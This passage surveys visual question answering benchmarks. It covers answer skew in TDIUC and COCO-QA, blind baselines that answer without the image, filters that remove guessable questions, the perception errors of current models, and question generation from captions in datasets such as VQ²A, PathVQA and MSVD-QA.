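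The types differ enormously in size. Questions about whether an object is present number 657,134, while those about what an object can be used for number only 521. This makes the choice of average important:

| Model | Simple accuracy | Mean-per-type | Harmonic mean-per-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain four-layer network | 81.07% | 60.87% | 42.80% |
| MCB without attention | 79.20% | 65.75% | 58.03% |
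| MCB with attention | 81.86% | 67.90% | 60.47% |
| Recurrent answering units | 84.26% | 67.81% | 59.00% |

Attention here means that a model gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for the question. The recurrent answering units network works on the question in several passes. The harmonic mean divides the number of types by the sum of 1/*A* over all types, where *A* is the accuracy on each type, so one very low accuracy lowers it sharply.

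The plain network scores higher than MCB without attention on simple accuracy, but clearly lower on both of the other measures. Its lead in simple accuracy comes from two very large question types, and it does worse on most of the small ones.

Mean-per-type accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives types with few questions a lot of influence. On questions about what objects can be used for, the plain network scored 13.45% and MCB without attention scored 33.92%. These percentages are consistent with 23 and 58 correct answers out of 171 test questions. That difference of 35 questions accounts for about 1.7 of the 4.9 points between the two models' averages. MCB would still be ahead without it, but the scores in the last two rows, 67.90% and 67.81%, are too close to show which model is better.

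TDIUC also includes 366,654 "absurd" questions, which ask about something that isn't in the picture, such as the colour of a dog in a photograph without one. The correct answer is "Does not apply". To make them, Kafle and Kanan listed objects missing from each image and took questions about those objects from elsewhere in the dataset. The same question can be sensible for one image and absurd for another, so a model must use the image to distinguish the two cases.

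A model that received only the question got 96.71% of the absurd questions right, but only 6.77% of the same questions when they were asked about images where they made sense. It had evidently learned that certain questions usually have the answer "Does not apply", and gave that answer whether or not the question fit the image. MCB with attention scored 68.83% on the sensible versions. The absurd questions thus introduced a new bias toward one answer, which can be detected only by comparing results with those on the sensible versions.

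In TDIUC, Kafle and Kanan used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for questions about whether an object is present. The attention version of MCB, after training on the VQA dataset and Visual Genome, got 86.3% of the "yes" questions right but only 11.2% of the "no" questions. After training on TDIUC, the same model got 95.02% and 92.26% right. It could learn to detect objects, but the older data had done little to train it to answer "no".

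To compensate for some answers being more common than others within a question type, they also calculated the accuracy for each distinct answer and averaged the results. On questions that ask what kind of object is in the picture, such as what kind of furniture, the score of MCB with attention fell from 85.54% to 23.22%. The 25 most common answers cover more than 80% of these questions, and the model did badly on the rest.

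To test whether rare answers are harder to learn, Kafle and Kanan trained MCB only on questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times. For every question type, it did better on these questions than when it was trained on the full dataset, despite having far less data. This suggests that the model can learn rare answers but that training on skewed data biases it towards common ones.

### Skew in newer benchmarks

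"Two" is still a good guess for counting questions. It is the answer to more than 35% of those in TDIUC, and *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* reports that it is the answer to over half of those in VSI-Bench, a recent test of spatial reasoning about videos. In CV-Bench, which asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that involve one.

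The paper removes the most predictable questions. Like COCO-QA's program, it discards items to even out the answers, but it chooses them within each question type, using clues such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. This addresses the answer prior, which COCO-QA's count over the whole dataset could not do. Filters written by hand for each type removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

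After the researchers removed certain questions, the score of a video model trained on similar questions fell from 57.1% to 48.7% with the videos and from 44.7% to 32.0% without them. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When the researchers removed the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, so the improvement depended on which questions they removed.

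The filters changed the mix of question types, however. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so an overall score on the reduced version weights the question types differently from a score on the original. The researchers released the reduced version as a separate benchmark because of its different mix and smaller size.

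## What scores show when the image or the question is withheld

A skewed set of answers only matters if models exploit it, and blind baselines, which answer without seeing the image, measure how much they do. A blind score is a lower limit on what a model can score from the question's wording and the frequency of each answer, because a better blind model might score higher. The gain from adding the photographs is an estimate of what vision contributes.

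### What the gain leaves out

The gain from the image is a net figure, because seeing the image can also make a model answer wrongly. Each question lost this way cancels out one that the image helped with. For the COCO-QA question "What is sitting in a sink in the rest room?", the blind model that Ren and colleagues trained correctly answered "cat". Two of their models that had the image answered "toilet", presumably because they recognised a bathroom.

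The gain also doesn't show how much of the picture a model needed. For one COCO-QA question about the colour of a bowl, the correct answer is "blue". The blind model answered "white" and a model given the photograph answered "blue", so the question adds to the gain. Ren and colleagues then asked about the grey cat in the same photograph, and the model given the photograph answered "blue" again. It had apparently picked up a prominent colour without connecting it to the bowl.

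Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may not discourage guessing. Training lowers a model's average loss, −log *p*(*a* | *q*, *x*), where *x* is the image, *q* the question and *a* the correct answer. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best possible model that uses it by exactly

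*I*(*A*; *X* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *X*)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the answer after reading the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the image. If the answers to a yes/no question are evenly split and the image determines which is correct, the difference is 1 bit. For "What color are the trees?", where 70 of 73 majority answers in the VQA dataset are "green", the difference is at most about 0.25 bits if the other three share one answer. A model therefore has much less to gain from learning to use the image for the question about trees.

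### COCO-QA's baselines

Ren and colleagues withheld the image from some models and the question from others. Of the two models given only the question, one added up the word vectors, ignoring word order, and the other was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes words in sequence.

| What the model received | All | Object | Number | Colour | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type only (gives the most common answer) | 7.3% | 2.4% | 36.1% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
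| Question, ignoring word order | 37.5% | 37.3% | 43.6% | 34.8% | 40.8% |
| Question, LSTM | 36.8% | 35.9% | 45.3% | 36.3% | 38.4% |
| Image and question type | 43.0% | 40.7% | 29.3% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Image and question, ignoring word order | 55.9% | 58.7% | 44.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Image and question, LSTM | 53.3% | 56.5% | 46.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |

Without the image, a model given the full question scores about 30 points higher than one given only the question type. A question such as "What is the man riding?" has few plausible answers, even if answers are spread evenly across the dataset.

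Adding the image raised the accuracy of the model that ignores word order by another 18 points. The model given the image and only the question's type, not the question itself, scored higher overall than either blind model. It answered 41% of object questions correctly, probably in most cases by naming something prominent enough to appear in a caption.

Being given the type of answer expected helped the image-only model a lot. Kafle and Kanan's survey lists another image-only model, apparently without that information, which scored 34.4% on COCO-QA, compared with 39.2% for the question-only model in the same table. Whether the image or the question seems more useful therefore depends on whether the image-only model is given the answer type.

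### How little the models had to combine

The best single model in the table, at 55.9%, is a plain logistic regression on the image features and the summed word vectors. Its score for a possible answer *a* has the form

score(*a*) = image part(*a*, *x*) + question part(*a*, *q*)

The image part is the same whatever the question. In a photograph of a black cat on a red couch, it adds the same amount to the score for "black" whether the question is about the cat or the couch. Only the question part changes, and it reflects which colours couches and cats usually have in the training data. Such a model cannot find the couch in the picture and check its colour. It still answers more than half of COCO-QA correctly, which is good evidence that many of the questions don't require this kind of check.

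Ren and colleagues built another baseline for colour questions that works in a similar way:

*p*(*c* | *o*, *x*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *c*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)

Here *c* is a colour and *o* is the object in the question. The first factor comes from counting how often questions about each colour concern that object, and the second comes from the image-only model. In a photograph of a white bird against a blue sky, the image may suggest blue, but the counts make a blue bird unlikely. Adding these counts raised accuracy on colour questions from 42.7% to 49.0%, 3 points below the model with the image and the whole question.

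Ren and colleagues take the remaining 3 points as a sign that the image features connect colours to particular objects. That seems doubtful, because the logarithm of the product is a sum of an image part and a question part, the same form as the logistic regression. Neither model can use the question to locate the object it names. The gap more likely comes from training the two parts together.

One method answers each test question by finding the training questions with the most similar wording and photographs and using their answers. It did nearly as well as the colour counts did on colour questions. It got 45.0% of all COCO-QA questions right, and 48.0% of the object questions, so close matches in the training set account for much of the trained models' accuracy.

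### Scores on counting questions without counting

On number questions, the blind LSTM scored 45.3%, higher than two models with the image, which scored 44.1% and 44.8%. A third model with the image scored 46.1%, and the average of all three models' predictions scored 47.7%. The test set has 2,755 number questions, so sampling error alone can shift a score by a point or two. Only the averaged predictions have a lead over the blind LSTM that might be more than chance, and averaging often raises accuracy even if none of the models has learned anything new.

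The 46% score on counting questions is not evidence that the models counted, because always answering "two" scores 36% and using the question's wording adds another 9 points. The image-only model scored 29.3%, lower than always answering "two".

Ren and colleagues saw some signs of counting in individual answers. In very clean pictures with one kind of object, their models could sometimes count up to five or six, but failed when several kinds were present. If that ability was real, it affected too few questions to show clearly in the overall scores.

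Images also gave models little help with counting on the VQA dataset. Agrawal and colleagues found that adding the image lowered their LSTM's score on number questions from 35.7% to 35.2%, and that of a model that mostly ignored word order from 36.7% to 33.7%. Their best model gained 2 points from the image, but did particularly badly when the right answer was a larger number such as 5, 6 or 10. All these models received one list of features for the whole photograph, from a network trained to recognise objects. Such features need not record how many objects there are.

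### The same comparison on the VQA dataset

Over all questions, the LSTM scored 48.8% on the VQA dataset without the image and 53.7% with it. The image added about 5 points, less than a third of the 16.6 points it added for Ren and colleagues' LSTM on COCO-QA. By this test, scores on the caption-derived benchmark depended more on the image than scores on the human-written one did.

Ren and colleagues' LSTM treats the image as the first word of the question, while Agrawal and colleagues' processes the image separately. But Kafle and Kanan's survey includes models from one earlier paper that were run on both benchmarks. On COCO-QA, that paper's question-only model scored 39.2%, and its main model, which also used the image, scored 63.2%. On the VQA dataset, they scored 49.6% and 60.1%. The difference is again much larger on COCO-QA, at 24 points compared with 10.5.

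Breaking down the VQA scores shows where most of the difference comes from:

| VQA questions | LSTM without the image | LSTM with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| Number | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Other | 26.6% | 36.4% |

The image hardly helped with yes/no questions, which make up about 38% of the dataset and don't occur in COCO-QA. On the other questions it added almost 10 points.

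The two benchmarks score answers differently, so dividing each blind score by the score with the image makes the comparison a little fairer. Across all questions, the blind LSTM reaches 91% of the score with the image on the VQA dataset and 69% on COCO-QA. When yes/no and number questions are excluded, the figures are 73% and 67%. COCO-QA's apparent advantage is therefore mostly due to its lack of yes/no questions, which its program could not generate.

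The way the program chose answers may explain the advantage that remains. The program discarded many questions with common answers, which makes guessing harder, and the remaining answers are mostly prominent objects, which the image networks of 2015 were good at recognising. Ren and colleagues also point out that COCO's photographs resemble the ones those networks had trained on. A large gain from the image can therefore mean that the questions suit the network's abilities. For example, the image helps a network that recognises horses more on "What is the man riding?" than on "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", even though the first question isn't harder.

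On the VQA dataset, a model given only the image scored 28.1%, slightly less than the 29.7% from always answering "yes". This score is a poor measure of how much the pictures help, because a model given no information about whether the question is about a colour or a sport can hardly do better than answering "yes". It isn't comparable with the 43.0% on COCO-QA, where the model was given the question's type.

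As on DAQUAR, the blind LSTM did better than people who had only the question, scoring 48.8% against their 40.8%. It led by about 10 points on both yes/no and number questions. The LSTM had learned which answers the dataset contains. Agrawal and colleagues found that people give a noticeably different mix of colours and numbers when they have to imagine the picture.

### A misplaced figure for COCO-QA

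Kafle and Kanan's survey gives two different blind scores for COCO-QA. In the text, they put the score at 50% and call the gain from adding the image "comparatively modest", but their table lists 39.24%. The table is almost certainly right. It lists 49.56% for the same type of model on the VQA dataset, and another passage in the survey also gives 49.6% for that dataset, citing the same earlier paper. Ren and colleagues' own blind scores, 36.8% and 37.5%, are also close to 39%. The 50% in the text seems to be the VQA dataset's figure, attributed to COCO-QA by mistake.

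The mistake reverses the comparison, because a blind score of 50% would make COCO-QA look as easy to guess as the VQA dataset.

### Simple questions for a winning model

Kafle and Kanan also tested a combination of MCB models, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, on new questions. They used the object labels of COCO's validation images to identify which photographs contained people. They then asked, in three wordings, whether there was a person in the picture, with "yes" and "no" each the correct answer half the time.

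The model answered 47% of the 115,542 questions correctly, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. On the VQA dataset's yes/no questions, it had scored 83%. Kafle and Kanan attribute the poor result to the VQA dataset, on which the model was trained, rather than to the model's design. Their later results on TDIUC support this explanation, because MCB learned to answer "no" reliably after training on balanced questions.

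In a simpler model, the question can outweigh the picture. Like Ren and colleagues' logistic regression, the model scores each possible answer by adding an image part and a question part. For "Are there any people in the picture?", the question part was 8.50 for "no" and 8.23 for "yes" for every photograph. For one photograph, the image part was 2.57 for "no" and 2.71 for "yes", so the total was higher for "no" (11.07 to 10.94) even though the image part was higher for "yes". The image part would be the same for a question about dogs, so the model can't really check a photograph for people.

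The second test used photographs of seven sports. Kafle and Kanan asked the winning model 5,237 questions in each of three wordings:

| Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "What are they doing?" | 33.6% |
| "What are they playing?" | 78% |
| "What sport are they playing?" | 86.4% |

The photographs and correct answers stayed the same, so only the wording can explain the differences in scores. Kafle and Kanan conclude that the model relies too much on verbal clues. The lowest score, for "What are they doing?", may overstate this reliance because the question has other reasonable answers, such as "standing" or "waiting". The 8-point difference between the other two scores is better evidence, since both questions clearly ask for a game.

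The top score also shows that the model used the photographs, because the question alone doesn't reveal which of seven sports is pictured. But the model may have identified the sport from the setting, such as a tennis court or a snowy slope, without understanding what the people were doing.

### Choosing the true caption without the picture

Some tests give a model a photograph and two captions, and the model must pick the true one. An easy way to write the false caption is to edit the true one by rule, for example by swapping two nouns. "A man is riding a horse" then becomes "A horse is riding a man", which anyone can reject without seeing the photograph. *SugarCrepe* (2023) reported that programs scoring only the text could often pick the true caption.

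COCO-QA's rules can also produce odd sentences, but the odd wording appears in the question and doesn't reveal the answer. When the task is to choose between two captions, odd wording identifies the wrong one.

### Blind scores of current models

Models from the past two years can base their guesses on extensive knowledge of the world as well as on the answers in a benchmark's training set. Most of the newer tests also give them a list of options to compare.

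*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five smaller models from different companies the questions from 18 image benchmarks without the images. Each model answered every question eight times. On average, the models got 66.7% right on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

Video questions are no safer. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, withheld the videos from three benchmarks and gave models only the questions and options:

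| Benchmark | Random choice | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 57.1% | 63.4% |

VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, but the newer models could still answer many of the remaining ones that way. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores without the video rose on all three benchmarks, including by 8.4 points on VideoMMMU. A filter for guessable questions therefore goes out of date as models improve, and a higher total score on these benchmarks need not mean better vision.

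Zhang and colleagues give examples of this guessing. One question asks in which direction a person is pouring cooking oil. The wrong options include the sink, the floor and the counter, which leaves the wok. Another asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and one option is "It becomes more colorful". The first answer is easy to guess mainly because of the other options, so COCO-QA questions, which have no options, would not have this weakness.

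These percentages are not directly comparable to the blind scores of 2015. Random guessing scores 25% on VideoMME but almost nothing on COCO-QA, which doesn't list answer options. The older blind models had also trained on the benchmark's own questions, while current models have trained on huge amounts of text that may include a benchmark's answers.

### Answers about images that aren't there

When the image is withheld, current models often answer as if they had seen it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and gave them to models without the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details, including car licence plates and medical findings, more than 60% of the time.

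In one study, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70% to 80% of their scores on six established benchmarks when the images were withheld. On multiple-choice tests, this ratio overstates how much models can answer without the images, because random guessing contributes to both scores. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would earn 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%.

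Some of Asadi and colleagues' figures don't fit their claim that the score without images (the blind score) was always larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Blind scores are generally high, but they vary a lot between models.

Training a model to answer without the images raises the score further. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading models they tested with the X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

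The wording of the prompt also affects scores when the image is withheld. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was left out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, its score was lower with the explicit prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on additional patterns in the benchmark, but they didn't examine the model's internal workings. Whatever the cause, a test that asks for a guess can underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

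*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a model's answer may not come from the image even when the image is present, and tries to detect such answers from the model's internal activity. It also compares the answers given with and without the image, but treats the result only as an indirect sign. Identical answers may mean that the model guessed both times, but a model that looked carefully at a green tree would also say "green", just as it would if it guessed without the image.

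To stop models from answering without the right image, Ahmed and colleagues showed them each question with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind, and taught them to decline in the last three cases. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images, and afterwards to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. But in four runs with one model, the trained model also declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose image was correct.

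### What happens when guessable questions are removed

Yuan and colleagues removed a question if the five models tested without the image averaged more than 50% on it, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This eliminated 9,465 of 23,250 questions (40.7%). Further filters removed questions that nearly every model got right with the image, and others with faulty answers. Together, the filters lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 points but hardly changed their ranking (the rank correlation was 0.98).

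Asadi and colleagues used a stricter filter, which removed any question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. It left about a quarter of each benchmark, but many of the removed questions may have required the image. With five options, three models guessing independently at random would eliminate almost half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. The filter also selects questions on which the models' guesses are wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions with the images, below the 20% expected from chance, so this score can't measure its ability to interpret images. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

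*HumanSightBench* (2026) applies the check while the questions are being written. It tests each candidate question without the image, and removes or rewrites it if the answer follows from the wording or from common knowledge. The paper says that a model therefore can't get a high score by ignoring the image. VideoMME's history suggests that this holds only for models that are no better at guessing than the guessers used in the check.

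### What current models get wrong when they look

Withholding the image measures how well a model guesses, but it can't show what the model misses in a picture it does use, so researchers also have to look at its mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

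The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. They repeatedly made mistakes with objects that were partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring.

More reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and counted a set as passed only if the model answered all four correctly on each of four tries. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. If a model misperceives the picture, further reasoning apparently starts from the same mistake.

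People and the models found different questions hard. Among the candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical and rule-following ones (76%), while the order was reversed for the models. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and more than half of the questions have images, so the 73% does not estimate how often perception fails in ordinary use. The two weakest models also account for almost a third of all failures. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned the causes, though a second model agreed with it on 84% of cases.

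The results depend heavily on which questions are asked. Yuan and colleagues classified the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro made on their filtered benchmark, and attributed 22.8% to visual perception and 41.5% to faulty reasoning. Their questions include university-level science and visual logic puzzles, where a model can identify everything in the image correctly and still answer wrongly.

Models have nevertheless become better at counting since 2015. Ren and colleagues' models, which were given the photograph, counted no better than an LSTM given only the "how many" question. The best current models usually count correctly and tend to make mistakes when objects overlap. Of the 303 counting errors that Kelly and colleagues identified, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element.

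## From parser rules to neural and language-model question writers

Ren and colleagues' program builds each question by rearranging a caption, and its questions can have only four kinds of answer. From 2020 onwards, researchers used trained language models for some or all of this work. Most of these programs generate training data, because a model can learn from far more questions than researchers can afford to buy. Some also generate test questions, where a wrong answer key directly distorts the scores.

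### Templates, semantic roles and rewording

In *WeaQA*, Banerjee, Gokhale and colleagues (2020) generated questions from COCO's captions in three ways so that they could train models without any questions written by people.

One method extends the 2015 templates to yes/no questions. "A man is wearing a hat and sitting" becomes "Is there a man wearing a hat and sitting?" with the answer "yes". To produce a question with the answer "no", the program either negates the sentence or replaces the object with something similar that is absent from the picture, as in "Is there a dog wearing a hat and sitting?" A model could guess "no" to that question without the picture, since dogs seldom wear hats.

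Another method generates questions from semantic roles, which record who did what, to whom and where. From a caption about a girl "holding an apple sitting in an empty open field", a trained model produces "what is someone holding?" (answer: "an apple") and "where is someone sitting?" (answer: "an empty open field"). The word "someone" keeps the questions short but makes them vague. If two people in a picture are holding different things, the first question has two right answers.

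The program also rewords the template questions, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into another language and back. Translation into Spanish and back changed "Is the girl who is to the left of the sailboats wearing a backpack?" to "Does the girl to the left of the sailboats carry a backpack?"

The method produced about 600,000 template questions, 400,000 reworded ones and 2.5 million from semantic roles. Answers in the last group average 6.3 words, compared with 1.1 in VQA v2, so most of the generated data looks quite unlike the questions people write. About 200 of VQA's answers never occur in the generated data. Banerjee and colleagues give the examples of clock times and sports team names, which captions don't mention.

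### One model asks and another answers

Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues (2022), in *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions*, kept the parser but used it only to find possible answers. Their method is called VQ²A, and Google Research's *Rewriting Image Captions for Visual Question Answering Data Creation* describes it too. It works as follows:

1. A parser analyses the caption, and the program collects every word or phrase that could be an answer. These include noun phrases, verbs, adjectives and short prepositional phrases.
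2. A language model (the question model) receives the caption and one of these candidates, and writes a question that the candidate would answer.
3. Another language model (the answer model) receives the caption and the question, and answers it.
4. The program compares this answer with the candidate and drops the question if they have too little in common.
5. It attaches the remaining questions and answers to the photograph.

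Both models are versions of T5-XXL, a large text-only model. The question-generation model was trained on questions about written passages, not captions, but Changpinyo and colleagues inspected hundreds of its questions and found that it worked well on captions.

An earlier neural program considered only noun phrases as answers. This excludes most questions people ask, since only 32% of the answers in VQA v2's development set are nouns.

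The comparison in step 4 uses a score called token-level F1:

F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the number of words in the candidate, *b* is the number in the answer model's reply, and *m* is the number they share. The researchers set the threshold by hand at 0.54. For the caption "two bears are laying down on the ice", they publish these results:

| Candidate | Question | Answer model's reply | F1 | Kept? |
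|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | How many bears are laying on the ice? | two | 1.0 | yes |
| bears | What are the two animals laying on the ice? | bears | 1.0 | yes |
| two bears | How many bears are laying on the ice? | two | 1.0 | yes |
| laying | What are the bears doing? | laying down on the ice | 0.4 | no |
| laying down | What are the bears doing? | laying down on the ice | 0.7 | yes |
| ice | Two bears are laying down on what? | the ice | 1.0 | yes |
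| the ice | Where are the bears laying? | on the ice | 0.7 | yes |
| on the ice | Where are the bears laying? | on the ice | 1.0 | yes |
| no | Are the bears sleeping? | yes | 0.0 | no |
| yes | Are the bears on the ice? | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| zero | How many people are sitting down? | none | none | yes |

The scores fit the formula if "the" doesn't count as a word. "Laying" shares one word with the four-word reply "laying down on ice", which gives 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4. "Laying down" shares two, which gives 4/(2 + 4) = 0.67. Both candidates led to the question "What are the bears doing?", so the program keeps it with only the longer answer. The score of 1.0 for "two bears" and "two" looks wrong. It should be 0.67, though the question would pass either way.

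Nine of the eleven candidates survive, and they include seven different questions. COCO-QA's program could produce at most two questions from this caption, one with the answer "two" and one with the answer "bears". It can't produce a question about where the bears are, because the location phrase begins with "on" instead of "in". It also can't produce yes/no questions or questions about what the bears are doing.

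VQ²A generated about 3.5 million training questions from 114,900 COCO photographs, or about 30 per photograph. COCO-QA has roughly one.

The method also reduces COCO-QA's problem with correct answers that are worded differently, because a question can have several accepted answers. For example, "the ice" and "on the ice" are both accepted for "Where are the bears laying?" For the evaluation questions, Changpinyo and colleagues expand or reduce each set of answers to ten, to match the format of the VQA dataset. But these answers come from phrases in captions, so they can't show whether ten people looking at the picture would agree.

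### Yes, no and zero

The program adds "yes" and "no" to the list of candidate answers for every caption. The question model must then write one question whose answer is "yes" according to the caption and one whose answer is "no". In the example, it wrote "Are the bears sleeping?" for "no", but the answer model gave "yes", so the filter dropped the question. The caption doesn't determine the answer, since bears that are lying down may or may not be asleep.

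To make a question whose answer is zero, the program picks a random "how many" question from another photograph's caption and changes its answer to "zero". It doesn't check these questions, because a caption about bears, for example, gives no information about whether the picture also shows people sitting down. The researchers inspected 200 of these questions and found that the true count was above zero in about 4.5% of them.

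Borrowing a question from another photograph has an advantage over inventing one about something unlikely. The same question can also appear with its original photograph and a non-zero answer, so its wording doesn't reveal that the answer is zero.

### A filter that never sees the picture

The filter is meant to catch anything the question model adds that the caption doesn't support. Both models process only text, so neither can compare the question with the photograph. Changpinyo and colleagues assume that nearly everything in a caption is visible in the image. If a caption writer mistook a wolf for a dog, the question and answer would repeat the mistake and still pass the filter.

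The filter also tends to keep questions that can be answered from the caption alone. When people answered questions from the VQA dataset, reading one caption improved their accuracy over guessing by only 39% as much as seeing the photograph did. VQ²A can word questions about a caption in many more ways than the 2015 rules could, but it still can't ask for details that no caption mentions.

Four of the researchers checked 800 sampled items against their images and judged 87.3% valid, meaning that the answer was justified. They also checked 800 items from Conceptual Captions, which has 3.3 million web images with the descriptions that web pages attach to them, and judged 66.0% valid. The method was the same, so the captions probably account for most of the difference. COCO's caption writers followed detailed instructions, while a web description may include an opinion or something only the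 photographer knew.

All four raters judged 50 of the items in each set. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.71 for COCO and 0.59 for the web images. They were rating the output of their own method, and they didn't judge whether a question sounded natural or whether its answer could be guessed without the image.

An error rate of nearly 13% on COCO isn't clearly lower than that of the parser rules. A rough estimate based on one model's mistakes put wrong or doubtful answers at about 14% of COCO-QA's test questions, although the two checks used different standards. The range of questions improved more clearly.

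### Questions from pathology textbooks

Generating questions from captions is especially useful in medicine, where the people qualified to write them have little time. *PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses 4,998 images of diseased tissue and organs from two pathology textbooks and an online teaching library. A program turns the captions into 32,799 questions using parse-tree rules much like COCO-QA's. PathVQA has more question types than COCO-QA, including "when", "how" and "whose", and half of its questions are yes/no. To create a question whose answer is "no", the program replaces a phrase in the question with a random phrase of the same grammatical category from another caption.

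The researchers write that they proofread every question, but their paper includes some strange ones, which may be output from before proofreading. Two examples are "The tumor cells and whose nuclei are fairly uniform, giving a monotonous appearance?" and "what of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels does microscopy show?" In the second, the program moved "coagulative necrosis" out of the longer phrase "coagulative necrosis of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels", an error that COCO-QA's A-over-A principle is meant to prevent.

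Textbook captions are also written to teach, so they can state facts that the image doesn't show. For example, the caption "After 1 year of abstinence, most scars are gone" became the question "When are most scars gone?", but a single image can't show how long the scars took to disappear. COCO's instructions to its caption writers ruled out most statements of this kind.

Six years later, in *PathOPEN*, Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked five pathologists to rate some of PathVQA's questions alongside new ones that two other pathologists had written for tissue images. The raters could mark an item as impossible to score if they couldn't understand its question or image, or if it didn't support a judgement. They did this in about 17% to 18% of ratings of PathVQA's open-ended questions, and for 17 of 50 yes/no questions from PathVQA. For the new questions, they did it in 1.3% of open-ended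 ratings and for none of the 230 yes/no questions.

The sample probably isn't typical of PathVQA. Naeem and colleagues had first removed images that seemed not to show stained tissue, then open-ended items whose question or answer had fewer than five words. The second filter excluded 86% of the open-ended items left after the first. Only one pathologist rated each item, and the share of yes/no questions they couldn't score varied by as much as 70 percentage points between pathologists, so 17 out of 50 is a rough figure. The difference from the new questions is still large, and the rating sheets didn't show which dataset an item came from.

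Language models have since replaced the rules here too. In *HAIBU-ReMUD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave whole pages from ultrasound textbooks to GPT-4o or Gemini, which wrote questions and answers about each picture. Gemini then scored whether the page supported the questions and answers and how well the text matched the picture. The researchers also added ultrasound-related questions from PathVQA, which may include some of PathVQA's errors.

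*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. One set of questions in its benchmark began as 900 candidates generated from a teaching atlas. Two pathologists removed candidates that were ambiguous, gave away the answer in their wording, or had an answer that the image didn't support well enough. The final set has 600 questions, 120 in each of five categories, so some of the other 300 may have been removed only to keep the categories equal.

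### Questions from video descriptions

Two widely used video benchmarks, MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, also come from text. According to the *VideoQA* project page, their creators ran a question-generation tool on existing descriptions of two video collections. *End-to-End Video Question-Answer Generation with Generator-Pretester Network* (2021) points out that such a tool can miss an important object or relation if the description gives it only a word or two.

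The wording often resembles COCO-QA's. *Self-Adaptive Sampling for Efficient Video Question-Answering on Image–Text Models* (2023) gives two MSVD-QA questions about one video. One asks what a small dog "wildly" plays with, and the other asks "what wildly plays with a ball?" They appear to come from the same description, and each contains the other's answer.

*Towards Fast Adaptation of Pretrained Contrastive Models for Multi-channel Video-Language Retrieval* (2022) reports a check of 50 random MSRVTT-QA items. The check found grammatical errors in 24% of the questions, ambiguity in 10%, and a mismatch with the video in 6%, such as a wrong description of an action. With only 50 items, the true share of ungrammatical questions could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

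Some of the errors must come from the captions. For *The Role of the Input in Natural Language Video Description* (2021), 21 people checked the captions of MSVD, the collection behind MSVD-QA, and found at least one error in 24.62% of the test captions. These errors varied in severity, and not all would spoil a question. But a program that reads only the caption cannot detect when it describes the wrong action.

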